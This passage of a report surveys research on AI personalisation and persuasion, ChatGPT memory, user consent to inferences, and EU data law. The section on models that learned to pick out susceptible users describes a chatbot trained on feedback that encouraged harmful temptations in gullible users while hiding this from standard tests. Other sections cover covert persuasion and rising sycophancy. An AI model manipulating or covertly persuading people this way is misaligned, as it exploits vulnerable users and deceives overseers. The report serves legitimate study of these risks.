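pd − (1 − p)d = (2p − 1)d

Suppose a charity writes to 1,000 people. A letter matched to the recipient's traits brings in five more donations per 100 recipients than a general letter would, and a mismatched letter brings in five fewer. If the charity's model is right about 60% of the people, it gains 30 donations from those 600 and loses 20 from the other 400. The net gain is 10 donations, a fifth of the 50 that perfect guesses would have brought.

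The table applies the formula to the accuracies from earlier sections. A guess counts as correct if it puts a person on the right side of the median.

| Basis of the guess | Correct guesses | Share of d that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Values, from browsing and phone records | 57% | 14% |
| Traits, from digital data in an average study | 60% | 20% |
| Values, as judged by an acquaintance | 66% | 32% |
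| Traits, from likes, with a very large training sample | 69% | 38% |

These shares depend on how much worse a mismatched letter does than a general one. If a mismatched letter loses twice what a matched one gains, the charity has to be right more than two thirds of the time for tailoring to do better than a general letter. If a mismatched letter does no worse than a general one, the surviving share is p, or 60% in the charity's case.

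A persuader can also write only to the people whose traits are easiest to guess. If predictions correlate with a trait at 0.30 and both follow a bell curve, about 71% of the people in the top and bottom tenths of the predictions are on the predicted side of the average. By writing only to them, the charity would keep about 42% of d, twice as much as when it writes to everyone. Matz and colleagues did something similar by choosing likes linked to extreme trait scores. Inaccurate inference therefore protects people with middling predicted scores better than people with extreme ones.

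### Language models with a profile to work from

Language models have made it easy to write a different message for every recipient. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* tested AI-written iPhone adverts designed for particular personality traits. It compared people's reactions with their trait scores and did not try to infer the traits from behaviour. More extraverted people found the advert for extraverts more effective, and the same was true of openness. For each standard deviation increase in extraversion, people said they would pay $33 more for the phone in the extraverted advert. The equivalent figure for openness was $19, which could be due to chance. These were answers to a survey, and people might not actually pay the prices they stated.

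*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of personalisation separately from other influences on a model's persuasiveness. In its experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models that argued for a position on a political issue, and rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. The researchers trained others on earlier conversations, together with participants' opinions and reasons and nine further facts, such as age and party. Participants supplied all of this information themselves, so the models did not have to infer it.

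Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points, and no version of it added more than 1. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points, compared with telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in the training OpenAI gave them after the initial stage differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. On the charity's assumptions, a persuader who had to guess the personal information, and was right 60% of the time, would gain less than 0.1 of a point from personalisation.

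Moral reframing, one of the eight strategies the researchers tested, is close to the feared use of inferred values to persuade people. It presents an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, for instance by recommending a carbon tax to a patriot as a way to rely less on foreign oil. Models told to use this strategy were less persuasive than models given the basic instruction. But the researchers did not give the models a values questionnaire for each participant, so the models may have misjudged what people cared about, or judged it correctly and still written weaker arguments.

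Personalisation may add little to a conversation because the model can already respond to what each person says. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written in advance, and one possible reason is that it could answer each person's objections. If Ines says that a temporary contract would ruin her chance of a mortgage, the model can address that concern without having inferred anything about her values. Her objection is also specific to the question being discussed, as were most of the stable differences between people in the tests on digital twins.

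The information in these conversations was often wrong. The more persuasive version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the false claims themselves persuaded people, but false claims can still mislead people whether or not the model has a profile of them.

### Why AI beat the debaters

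AI has become good at persuading people without tailoring its messages. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. AI systems changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, although the debaters included four world champions, had helped to choose the issues and had spent about eight paid hours preparing. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and a conversation with a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

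AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had since been coached disappeared, which suggests that it had not won by reading people better. The number of checkable claims in its conversations also fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, this number predicted persuasiveness very well, and inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

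The human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others. This is weaker evidence about appeals to values than a randomised comparison would be, because the persuaders chose their own approach and may have appealed to values with the most stubborn listeners.

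Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

The people in these experiments had a conversation about a set topic, but an assistant secretly influencing Ines would have to do it while she asked about recipes and spreadsheets. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 American voters who used a chatbot the researchers had built. After four weeks of ordinary use, one group's chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against each person's position on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everybody, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The researchers had asked for people's positions in a survey, so the chatbot did not have to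 infer them.

Eight weeks of this changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction. The margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect could be zero. On a broader scale of three questions, opinion moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. That conversation changed support by 21 points and opinion on the broader scale by 0.36 standard deviations.

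Much of the difference arose because the chatbot had few chances to make its argument. It brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news to encourage it. But the effect was also small among people who heard the argument. Velez and colleagues estimate it at 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A typical covert mention was 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it.

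The tenfold gap on the broader scale may partly reflect timing, because participants answered the questions immediately after the open conversation. If the open conversation's effect faded as much as AI's effect did in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.05 within months, close to the covert result. How quickly covert persuasion fades is unknown.

Tailored arguments might have worked better. The researchers asked participants who already used an AI assistant to bring a summary of their preferences from it, but did not test whether this information made the chatbot more persuasive. They describe the effects in earlier research on political microtargeting as similarly modest. That research includes a 2024 experiment by Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts with messages written by a language model, and *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, in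 which four British samples of 440 to 804 people rated how persuasive they found political adverts. Such ratings are an imperfect guide to persuasion, since they correlate with people's attitudes or intentions at only 0.41, according to a meta-analysis the study cites.

### Small effects on many people

A small average effect can still matter to whoever funds the persuasion. If a million people vote on a proposal, persuading 1% of them to switch sides changes 10,000 votes, and Velez and colleagues accept that an effect as small as theirs could decide a close election. Rival campaigns can target the same voters and partly cancel each other out. A company that controls a popular chatbot has no rival within that chatbot, so its influence would all push in one direction. However, outside observers could ask the chatbot the same questions over time and check whether its answers began to favour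 one side.

An average effect also does not show who was affected. A shift of 0.4 points could mean that everyone moved by 0.4, or that 2% of people moved by 20 points and the rest did not move. The second would be far worse if the 2% were people in trouble, and it would be hard to detect if the researchers did not know whom to look for.

### Models that learned to pick out susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed how a model could learn to find such people without anyone asking it to. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, to produce replies that would earn a thumbs-up from users played by other language models. In one setting, these simulated users talked to the chatbot as if to a therapist about temptations such as drugs, violence or theft. Some approved when the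 chatbot encouraged the temptation, while the others approved of sound advice.

The chatbot learned to treat susceptible users differently from everyone else, even when they made up only 2% of users, because this earned the most approval. Most users would have disapproved if it had encouraged everyone, and training would have rewarded only sound advice if every user had wanted it. The chatbot recognised susceptible users from descriptions of their character, which implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on it, and it continued to give everyone else good advice. The model therefore completed two of the three steps, inferring a trait from text and tailoring its message, but the experiment involved no real users and so could not test whether the messages changed people.

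This is manipulation by the definition above, because it works through a weakness and would fail with a user who was thinking clearly. It is also hard to catch, because the chatbot nearly always gave ordinary users good advice, and the trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into the training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but in some cases the chatbot then learned subtler forms of manipulation.

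Inaccurate inference gives vulnerable people little protection from a deliberate manipulator either. Suppose 20 people in 1,000 are prone to problem gambling, and a model detects them with an AUC of 0.88. With the cut-off from the earlier example, it would flag 16 of the 20, along with 196 others. The model would be poor at diagnosis, but an online casino loses almost nothing by advertising to 196 people who scroll past. Matz and colleagues warn of this use, and add that the same method could direct people with early signs of depression towards professional help.

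The susceptible users in Williams and colleagues' experiment were unusually easy to recognise because the researchers made sure that their descriptions revealed their susceptibility. Real users rarely say outright that they are gullible, though someone who tells a chatbot every night that it is the only one who understands them comes close to doing so.

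## Assistants that adapt to each user: proposals and observed practice

A model that can pick out susceptible users could also use that skill to give Ines better advice about her job. Personalised alignment means fitting an AI system's behaviour to the values or preferences of each user. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, but today's assistants rely mostly on the simplest, keeping notes.

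### Why one average suits few people

Developers usually train an assistant by having people compare pairs of answers to the same request. A reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score, and the developers then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. An answer gets the same score whoever is asking, so the assistant learns the average taste of the people who made the comparisons.

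Suppose Ines and her brother both ask whether to leave a permanent job for a better-paid temporary one. The assistant could give a cautious answer that starts with the risks, or a bold one that starts with the opportunities. Ines would pick the cautious answer 83% of the time and her brother 17%. Overall, each answer wins half the time, so the reward model scores them equally and the assistant has no basis for choosing between them. If 60 users in 100 were like Ines, the assistant would learn to give everybody the cautious answer, and the other 40 would get the one they liked less. Collecting more comparisons would not help, because the problem comes from averaging across users.

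### Notes and value profiles

The simplest way to adapt an assistant to a user is to leave the model unchanged and have software save notes about the user, then add the relevant ones to the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. In an example from OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 announcement about ChatGPT's memory, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash control in their underwater photography setup. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a long checklist and leaves the user to work out which parts are compatible. With memory, it recommends a trigger that fits the camera, housing and flashes it has on record.

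This takes little inference because the user had already mentioned the equipment. When a request goes beyond the notes, the model has to generalise from them, and its accuracy on question-specific views is low.

A written value profile is a note about a person's priorities. Ines's might read: "Puts security well ahead of excitement, wants to live near her parents, likes to hear the risks first." She can read and correct it, unlike a set of numbers inside a model. But two people with the same profile may disagree about whether to take a temporary contract. An assistant can also apply a general statement in the profile too widely, for instance by recommending dull holidays to someone who cares about security mainly at work.

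### A reward model with a term for each user

Developers can also change the reward model so that an answer's score depends on who is asking:

rᵤ(a) = s(a) + wᵤ · f(a)

Here s(a) is how good answer a is for any user, f(a) measures a feature of the answer, and wᵤ is how much user u likes that feature. A real system would need many features, but this example uses only caution. Ines has a w of 0.8, and her brother has a w of −0.8.

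| Answer | s | f (caution) | Reward for Ines | Reward for her brother | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Bold | 1 | −1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Bold, with invented salary figures | −2 | −1 | −2.8 | −1.2 | −2.0 |

The average column has the same tie as before, but the personal columns give each sibling the right answer. Because of the shared term, neither sibling gets the answer with invented figures. Her brother's taste for boldness is too weak to put it ahead of even the cautious answer.

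The exponential formula for choices turns these rewards into probabilities. With two answers and β set to 1, the chance of picking the first is

P = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ)

where d is the difference in reward. For Ines d is 1.6, which gives the 83% above. Training runs this calculation backwards to find her w from her choices, and this takes a lot of choices. If she has compared five pairs and picked the cautious answer four times, the plausible range for her w runs from about −0.4 to 1.8, so she might even prefer boldness slightly. After 50 comparisons in the same proportion it runs from about 0.3 to 1.0. Few users will sit through 50 comparisons, so a developer would probably start everybody at the average and borrow from users who have chosen similarly. Borrowing of this kind is what let the best methods in Jiang's tests beat the most common answer.

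A personal reward still measures what people pick, which may differ from what they would endorse. If users tend to prefer answers that flatter them, the shared term s will reward flattery for everyone, and a personal term can increase that reward for the users who like flattery most. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated thumbs-up ratings learned very similar behaviour.

### Asking when unsure

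An assistant can also ask. If its best guess is right with probability p, a wrong guess costs the user L, and answering a question costs c in time and irritation, then asking is worthwhile when

(1 − p)L > c

At 60% confidence, the assistant should ask whenever a mistake would be more than two and a half times as bad for the user as having to answer a question. At 95%, the mistake has to be more than 20 times as bad. Guessing is therefore fine for a recipe, but an assistant that is 99% sure Ines would decline a job offer should still check with her first, since losing the job would be far worse for her than answering a hundred questions.

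The rule depends on the assistant's confidence matching its accuracy. In Yun's study the model wrongly inferred, with 95% confidence, that avoiding shame mattered greatly to the business analyst. An overconfident assistant will skip the questions it most needs to ask. The formula also slightly undervalues questions, because an answer about temporary contracts will be useful again when another one comes up.

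### How far personalisation should go

In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) start from the observation that people may legitimately disagree about conversational norms and the values or ideologies that guide how they communicate. They weigh the benefits and risks of personalisation for individuals and society. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) gives examples of such benefits and risks. Students could get tailored teaching, and patients could get advice that combines medical knowledge with their own profile, although the medical uses need rigorous validation. But sophisticated personalisation may mainly benefit people who are good with technology, and content selected to suit each user could create echo chambers.

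Kirk and colleagues propose a framework with three tiers. National or supranational rules set the outer limits, organisations set narrower ones, and users personalise the assistant within both. For example, the law might forbid assistants from helping with fraud. The hospital where Ines works might require its assistant to follow the official drug guidelines, but Ines would still decide whether she hears the risks first.

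This addresses the worry that personalisation means giving everybody whatever they ask for, and it respects pluralism better than a single standard does. An assistant built on average preferences favours the 60 users over the 40. The tiers leave open how wide the limits should be, though, and a government could use the top tier to suppress opinions it dislikes. They also work less well against harms that build up slowly. Each answer Ines gets over a year could be acceptable, yet together they could leave her with a lopsided view of pension reform. A rule about permitted answers would not catch this, so somebody would have to study what happens to users over time.

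### What ChatGPT saved about its users

The best evidence on assistants in actual use comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, in which Dash and colleagues analysed chat histories that 80 ChatGPT users had requested from OpenAI and donated. The histories contained 2,050 saved memories, belonging to 65 of the users. The researchers counted a memory as requested if the user's preceding message contained an expression such as "remember", "save" or "note that". By this measure, users had requested only 4% of the memories, and ChatGPT had created the other 96% unprompted. The 96% may be slightly too high, because the search could miss requests worded differently, such as "from now on, call me Ines".

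A larger sample suggests a similar result. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella used GPT-5 to label 12,112 memories from 766 users and found signs of an explicit request in only 0.6%. Garimella calls the analysis a first pass. OpenAI describes saved memories as relying on "strong cues", such as an instruction to remember a trip, but the cues were evidently often weaker than that. For example, one user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana.

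Dash and colleagues found psychological content in 52% of memories, but they counted a broad range of mental states, not only values. Of these psychological memories, 73% contained a "desire", which could be any preference, wish or goal. Only 11% (about 6% of all memories) contained a "belief", the category that explicitly includes values, along with people's views of themselves and the world. Lasting goals may also appear among the desires, mixed with everyday preferences. In Garimella's sample, about 65% of memories contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the user works.

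Most of these memories are things a competent secretary would write down, but some are much more personal. In Dash's sample, 28% of the memories contained personal data, and 35% of the people had health information in theirs. Garimella found identifying details about other people, such as children's ages and spouses' employers, in 703 memories, so Ines's parents could appear in hers even if they have never used ChatGPT.

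The memories are fairly faithful to what people wrote. In a test by Dash and colleagues, GPT-4o judged that 77% of the memories stated or paraphrased something the user had said, 14% followed logically from it, and the remaining 9% had weak support or none. Dash and colleagues also describe 84% of the memories as directly grounded in the user's own context, but this is weaker evidence. By their definition, the figure is the share of a memory's words that occur somewhere in that context. It reaches 84% only when the context includes earlier memories and the whole conversation, and many words would match by chance in such a long history. Compared with the latest message alone, the share is 47%.

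ChatGPT's saved memories mostly recorded what users said, with little guessing about what kind of people they were. This is the safer way to personalise, because models do much better when someone has already stated an answer than when they have to infer one. It can still mislead when ChatGPT saves a passing remark as a permanent note.

The researchers also trained models to rewrite requests so that they reveal less. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a question about strategies for quitting cannabis. In over 94% of the rewritten requests, the sensitive information could no longer be tied to the user. The drawback is that the assistant lacks the information that the user wants to quit.

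### How memory works now

The study covered a 2024 feature in which ChatGPT wrote individual notes during conversations. In 2025, OpenAI added a background process that draws on many past chats, and in 2026 it introduced a version that continually revises a broader picture of the user. For example, if a note says that a user is going to Singapore in July, the system later changes it to say that they went. The 96% figure therefore describes an older design, and the newer one depends even less on users asking it to remember things.

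Users may also find it harder to check. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the summary that users can read may leave out details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary". By contrast, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* promises a list of everything its assistant Claude remembers. Claude's memory is on by default for individual users. Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence* reports that Gemini's use of past chats is also on by default, even for people who decline Personal Intelligence, Google's wider set of features. The table compares the three assistants as their makers described them between August and October 2026. The Gemini column is based on Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

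| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive subjects | Can enter memory if the user shares them | Gemini may use them if the user mentioned them | Left out unless the user opts in |
| What the user can see | A summary that may be incomplete | A summary the user can edit | A list of saved topics the user can edit |
| After the user deletes a chat | A separate saved memory can remain | Gemini stops using that chat to personalise | Memories made from it remain until deleted |

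By default, Claude's memory excludes health, religious beliefs and politics, but users can choose to include them. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of someone who wants recipes that account for a gluten allergy. Some information, such as criminal history and immigration status, stays out even then. Leaving politics out of memory limits what an assistant can carry between chats, but it does not stop a model from guessing a user's politics. GPT-4o could often tell Democrats from Republicans by what they wrote about other subjects.

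None of the three companies lists values among the things it wants its assistant to remember. OpenAI mentions preferences, projects and constraints, Google mentions facts, interests and preferences, and Anthropic mentions the user's role, projects, contacts and working style. OpenAI evaluates memory by whether ChatGPT carries useful context forward, follows stated preferences and keeps its information up to date. An assistant could pass all three tests and still fill Ines's Sunday evenings with email because that is how she has always spent them. To catch this, evaluators would have to ask users later whether they were glad of what the assistant did.

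### Memory and advertising

OpenAI also uses ChatGPT's memory to choose adverts. It matches them to the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier responses to adverts, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The company began testing adverts in the United States in February 2026 and had extended them to several other countries, including Britain, Brazil and Japan, by August. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion, although only adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan may see adverts.

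According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, users can turn personalisation off, so that only the current chat and basic context such as location or language affect which adverts they see. Personalised adverts are not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. No adverts appear near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. Advertisers receive totals such as views and clicks, but never users' chats or memories.

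These rules protect Ines's privacy from the recruitment agency better than they protect her from targeting. The agency would never learn that she values security. But OpenAI selects adverts partly by their expected outcomes, so its system could learn that people with chats like hers respond to promises of steady work, even if nobody identifies security as the value involved. Facebook's delivery system complicated the personality experiments in a similar way. How well such matching works in ChatGPT is unknown, but psychological targeting has produced only modest gains elsewhere, which is a reason not to assume that it is highly effective here.

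Another worry is that advertising could change an assistant's answers. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* explains why the company keeps Claude free of adverts. If a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant that depends on adverts has a reason to look for something to sell instead of exploring the causes. Anthropic argues that even clearly separate adverts reward a company for keeping people in the app, and that "the most useful AI interaction might be a short one". OpenAI says that its adverts run on separate systems and do not influence answers, and it makes this commitment: "We don't optimize for time spent."

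Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts, so the argument suits it commercially. Subscriptions also give a company some reason to keep people coming back. OpenAI can point out that adverts pay for access for people who would otherwise get less, which matters if personalisation is to reach people who are not well-off. Outsiders could test part of the dispute by asking the same questions from accounts with and without adverts and comparing the answers. In Kleinberg's model, longer sessions can mean either that users are better off or that they cannot stop, which is why OpenAI's commitment is the right kind to make.

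Google says that it does not use Gemini chats to show adverts and will tell users clearly if this changes. Android Authority (2026) reports that Google's chief business officer is open to adverts in the Gemini app. People who connect their photos to Personal Intelligence in Search may already see adverts personalised with that data, according to Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub*.

### What a profile does to the answers

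Knowing more about a user can make an assistant too agreeable. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of interactions from 38 people and tested models with and without those interactions as context. They measured two kinds of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. One is excessive agreement, such as praising a poor plan, and the other is mirroring, where the model's answer reflects the user's viewpoint.

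Agreement tended to rise when a model had context about the user, and it rose most with a memory profile. The increase was 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models also became more agreeable when given synthetic context, so part of the effect probably comes from simply having a long context. Whatever the cause, if Ines asks whether her plan to buy a second flat is sound, an assistant with months of notes about her may be less likely to tell her that it isn't.

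Mirroring increased only when the model could accurately infer the user's views. Inaccurate inference therefore gives users some accidental protection, which better inference would remove unless developers train models not to mirror. The study is small, and newer models may behave differently, but the finding gives some reason to doubt that assistants will improve simply by understanding people better.

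Adapting to a user's values can make an assistant's advice more useful, but adapting to the user's beliefs makes its answers less reliable. If Ines asks whether a pension reform is good for her, an assistant that knows she values security has good reason to focus on how safe her pension would be, but it should not change its forecast of the reform's cost because of the party she supports. A single profile may contain both values and beliefs, and training a model to please users does not specifically teach it to separate the two.

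Garimella suggests measuring this directly by writing several memory profiles, asking the model the same questions with each, and comparing the answers. If the estimated cost of the reform changed with the party in the profile, the model would be adjusting its factual claims to the user's politics.

### Showing users the model's picture of them

Lists of saved notes leave out what a model infers from the current chat. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) presents TalkTuner, a prototype that shows the chatbot's internal guesses about the user next to the conversation. Each guess, such as the user's gender, has a confidence from 0 to 100%. If the user changes the gender guess to "male", TalkTuner sets its confidence to 100% and the chatbot rewrites its reply to match.

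This goes further than editing a memory summary, because the user immediately sees how the guess affects the answer. A user who changed only the gender and got different career advice would learn something useful about the chatbot. A version that displayed its guess about the user's political views would let Ines run Garimella's experiment on herself.

Values would be harder to display well. People will immediately notice a wrong guess about their gender, but they are less sure how much they care about national security. The PhD student in Yun's study gave up his own high rating for the model's low one. Showing 90% confidence next to the guess might make people accept it even more readily. An assistant could reduce this problem by asking Ines for her own rating before showing its guess.

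## Consent: what users say and what the law requires

Ines can object when an assistant shows her its guess about her, but only after it has made the guess. She agreed only to terms that let it use her chats to personalise its answers. Agreeing to share information is different from agreeing to whatever a model can infer from it, and a consent form written for sharing does not obviously cover inference.

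### Why consent to data does not cover inferences

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, give the example of Alice, who asks a chatbot to help write a short email requesting sick leave. She doesn't mention her position at work, her relationship with her manager or her illness, yet the model can plausibly guess all three. Monteiro and colleagues distinguish such inferences from memories, which record what a user has said. Most of the notes in the study of ChatGPT accounts were memories in this sense.

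Alice can hardly consent to these guesses because she doesn't foresee them. Monteiro and colleagues cite research showing that people struggle to predict what a model can infer from a text and to reword the text to prevent the inference. People who liked curly fries on Facebook could not have known that this would count as a sign of high intelligence.

Most of the knowledge behind an inference comes from other people. Nobody could infer anything about a person's intelligence from their liking curly fries until researchers compared the likes and test scores of thousands of volunteers. If one volunteer had withdrawn, the model would have learned the same pattern from the rest, and someone could still have applied it to her. A right to forbid that would protect her better, but to use it she would have to know that the model exists. Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum, who study the ethics of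 information, call this problem "the tyranny of the minority", because the few who disclose something about themselves make it possible to guess the same thing about everyone who resembles them.

Even a refusal can reveal something about a user. If the people who tell an assistant not to remember their religion are mostly religious, choosing that setting is evidence that a user is religious.

### When a flow of information is out of place

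Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains what can be wrong with an inference even if nobody has stolen or leaked anything. It defines privacy as the flow of information according to the norms of the setting in which the person shared it, rather than as secrecy. Those norms depend on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms the recipient gets it. Ines's doctor may tell a specialist about her low moods but may not tell her employer, because the recipient and the terms are different.

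An inference can break these norms in two ways. The assistant might pass it to a new recipient, for example by telling the recruitment agency that Ines values security. The assistant might also turn one kind of information into another, as when Ines asks for a recipe and it makes a note about her faith. A rule against sharing data would not help her in the second case, because nothing has left the assistant.

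The theory is harder to apply to new technology, because people have had only a few years to think about what an assistant may conclude, compared with centuries to settle what a doctor may repeat. Nissenbaum asks whether a new flow of information serves the purposes of the setting. This test would let an assistant use a gluten allergy to suggest a recipe, but not to sell insurance. It doesn't settle whether the assistant may guess at Ines's mood to reply more gently, because people disagree about what an assistant is for.

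### What 18 users thought of inferences about themselves

Monteiro and colleagues asked eighteen regular ChatGPT users in the United States to rate inferences drawn from their own chat histories. The researchers built a tool that extracts facts from a person's exported messages, draws inferences from those facts and links each inference to the messages behind it. Participants browsed the inferences about themselves and then rated about twelve each, 215 in total. They had picked half of these, and the tool added others that it had classified as especially sensitive. The inferences concerned identity, psychological traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. Goals come closest to values, which the study did not examine separately.

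Participants were more curious than upset. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, and one compared the tool to a journal. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They were least comfortable with inferences they found both intrusive and surprising, which averaged 1.74, compared with 3.17 for those that were intrusive but unsurprising. One woman, on reading that she might be socially isolated, said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She hadn't expected the system to infer this from what she had written, though she didn't dispute the inference or regret writing it.

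Some inferences troubled people because they were true. Participants rated 166 of the 215 inferences as accurate, and 15 of these made them uncomfortable, including one about legal records related to gender identity and others about unpublished research. Another 22 made them uncomfortable and were, in their view, wrong. In one case, the tool treated a detail from a pasted job description as a fact about the applicant. Participants also saw no use in the system knowing 23 of the accurate inferences. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, didn't think it needed to remember anything about family.

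Comfort also depended on who would use an inference and for what. The table shows average ratings out of 5.

| Inferences | AI platform, to improve conversations | Advertisers, to target adverts | Other companies' tools, to act for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.75 | 2.58 | 2.34 |
| About interests | 4.17 | 2.89 | 2.61 |
| About relationships | 3.11 | 2.09 | 2.03 |

Even the nine participants with the strongest privacy concerns gave the platform an average of 3.56. People explained that they had chosen to deal with the platform but not with anyone else. However, each question paired a recipient with a purpose, so the ratings can't show whether people objected to advertisers or to advertising. The difference matters for ChatGPT because OpenAI uses memory to choose adverts without giving advertisers the chats. The platform, which is the recipient people trusted most, is therefore using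 their data for a purpose they disliked.

Participants wanted more specific controls than a single opt-out. They wanted to correct wrong inferences, withhold some accurate ones from other companies, and have inferences about a temporary task expire. Several objected to the system treating material they had pasted in for a task as evidence about themselves. Monteiro and colleagues suggest showing users each new inference with the messages behind it, so that they can accept or reject it before the assistant uses it.

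This would be much closer to real consent than accepting a set of terms. But an assistant can draw dozens of inferences a week, and someone who has to judge each one will soon accept everything, as many people do with cookie banners. Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge this burden but do not say what the right balance is. Stricter defaults for some subjects, such as relationships, would reduce the number of questions, but participants varied too much for a complete ban on any subject to suit everyone.

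The participants were mostly young, knew a lot about AI and were willing to upload their chat histories, so other users may be less relaxed about such inferences. The participants were also rating inferences that nobody had yet used against them.

### Larger surveys

Larger surveys also suggest that people's objections depend on the purpose. In 2021, Anastasia Kozyreva and colleagues published a survey of about 3,200 people in Germany, Britain and the United States. Respondents objected to personalised political campaigning and to the use of sensitive information, and views differed little between left and right. In each country, between 64% and 75% found personalised services more acceptable than collecting the data those services need. Someone who likes the recommendations but dislikes the data collection has not clearly consented to either.

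In a survey published in 2019 by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, 963 Facebook users looked at the list of interests and traits that Facebook had assigned to them. Facebook had given roughly half of them a political label, and 73% of those people said it described their views at least somewhat accurately. About three quarters of the users surveyed had not known that the list existed, and about half were uncomfortable with it. That is more discomfort than Monteiro's participants reported, perhaps because Facebook kept the list for advertising. Both surveys were done before AI assistants could remember their users, so they may not reflect what people expect of assistants that do.

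### When an inference counts as sensitive in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as their preferences, interests or behaviour. Inferring a user's values from their chats is therefore profiling. A company needs a legal ground for it, such as the user's consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the user's own interests.

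The rules are stricter for "special categories" of data, which include data revealing political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, health and sexual orientation. The GDPR forbids companies from processing such data unless an exception applies, and for a commercial assistant the relevant exception is usually explicit consent. Most of Schwartz's values are not on the list, so a note that Ines prizes security gets only ordinary protection, though a note that she puts religious tradition first would probably get stricter protection.

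The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has gradually extended the strict rules to inferences. The first case, *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), concerned declarations of interests that named a person's partner. A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but readers can deduce someone's sexual orientation from it, as *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data*, by the law firm Van Bael & Bellis, explains. The Court therefore held that publishing the name falls under the ban. *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, by the law firm Matheson, gives the test as whether data are "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information".

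In 2023, in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the CJEU ruled on data that Facebook collects when its users visit other websites. It held that the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data applies if the data can reveal, for example, a person's religion. It doesn't matter whether the information is correct, whether the company was looking for it, or whether it concerns the user or somebody else.

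The same judgment limits the defence that the user had already made the information public. Visiting a website does not make anything public, and a like does so only if the user has explicitly chosen beforehand to show it to an unlimited number of people. A company therefore could not use this defence to justify inferring someone's politics from likes that only friends can see.

The third case, *Lindenapotheke* (2024), concerned orders for medicines that only pharmacies may sell. According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *Prescription medicines and the GDPR*, the Court held that these orders are health data even if there is only a certain degree of probability that the products are intended for the customer. HÄRTING's *The handling of sensitive data in online shops* describes a narrower approach, which the Court's adviser, Advocate General Szpunar, had proposed but the Court did not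 adopt. He pointed out that people often buy medicines to keep in stock or for somebody else, and wanted courts to consider all the circumstances before deciding that an order reveals anything about the buyer's health.

### Recipes for Lent

Suppose Ines asks her assistant for a meatless dinner every Friday in Lent. The assistant concludes that she is a practising Catholic, saves this, and later suggests a charity run by nuns. Ines isn't religious, but her parents are, and they eat with her on Fridays.

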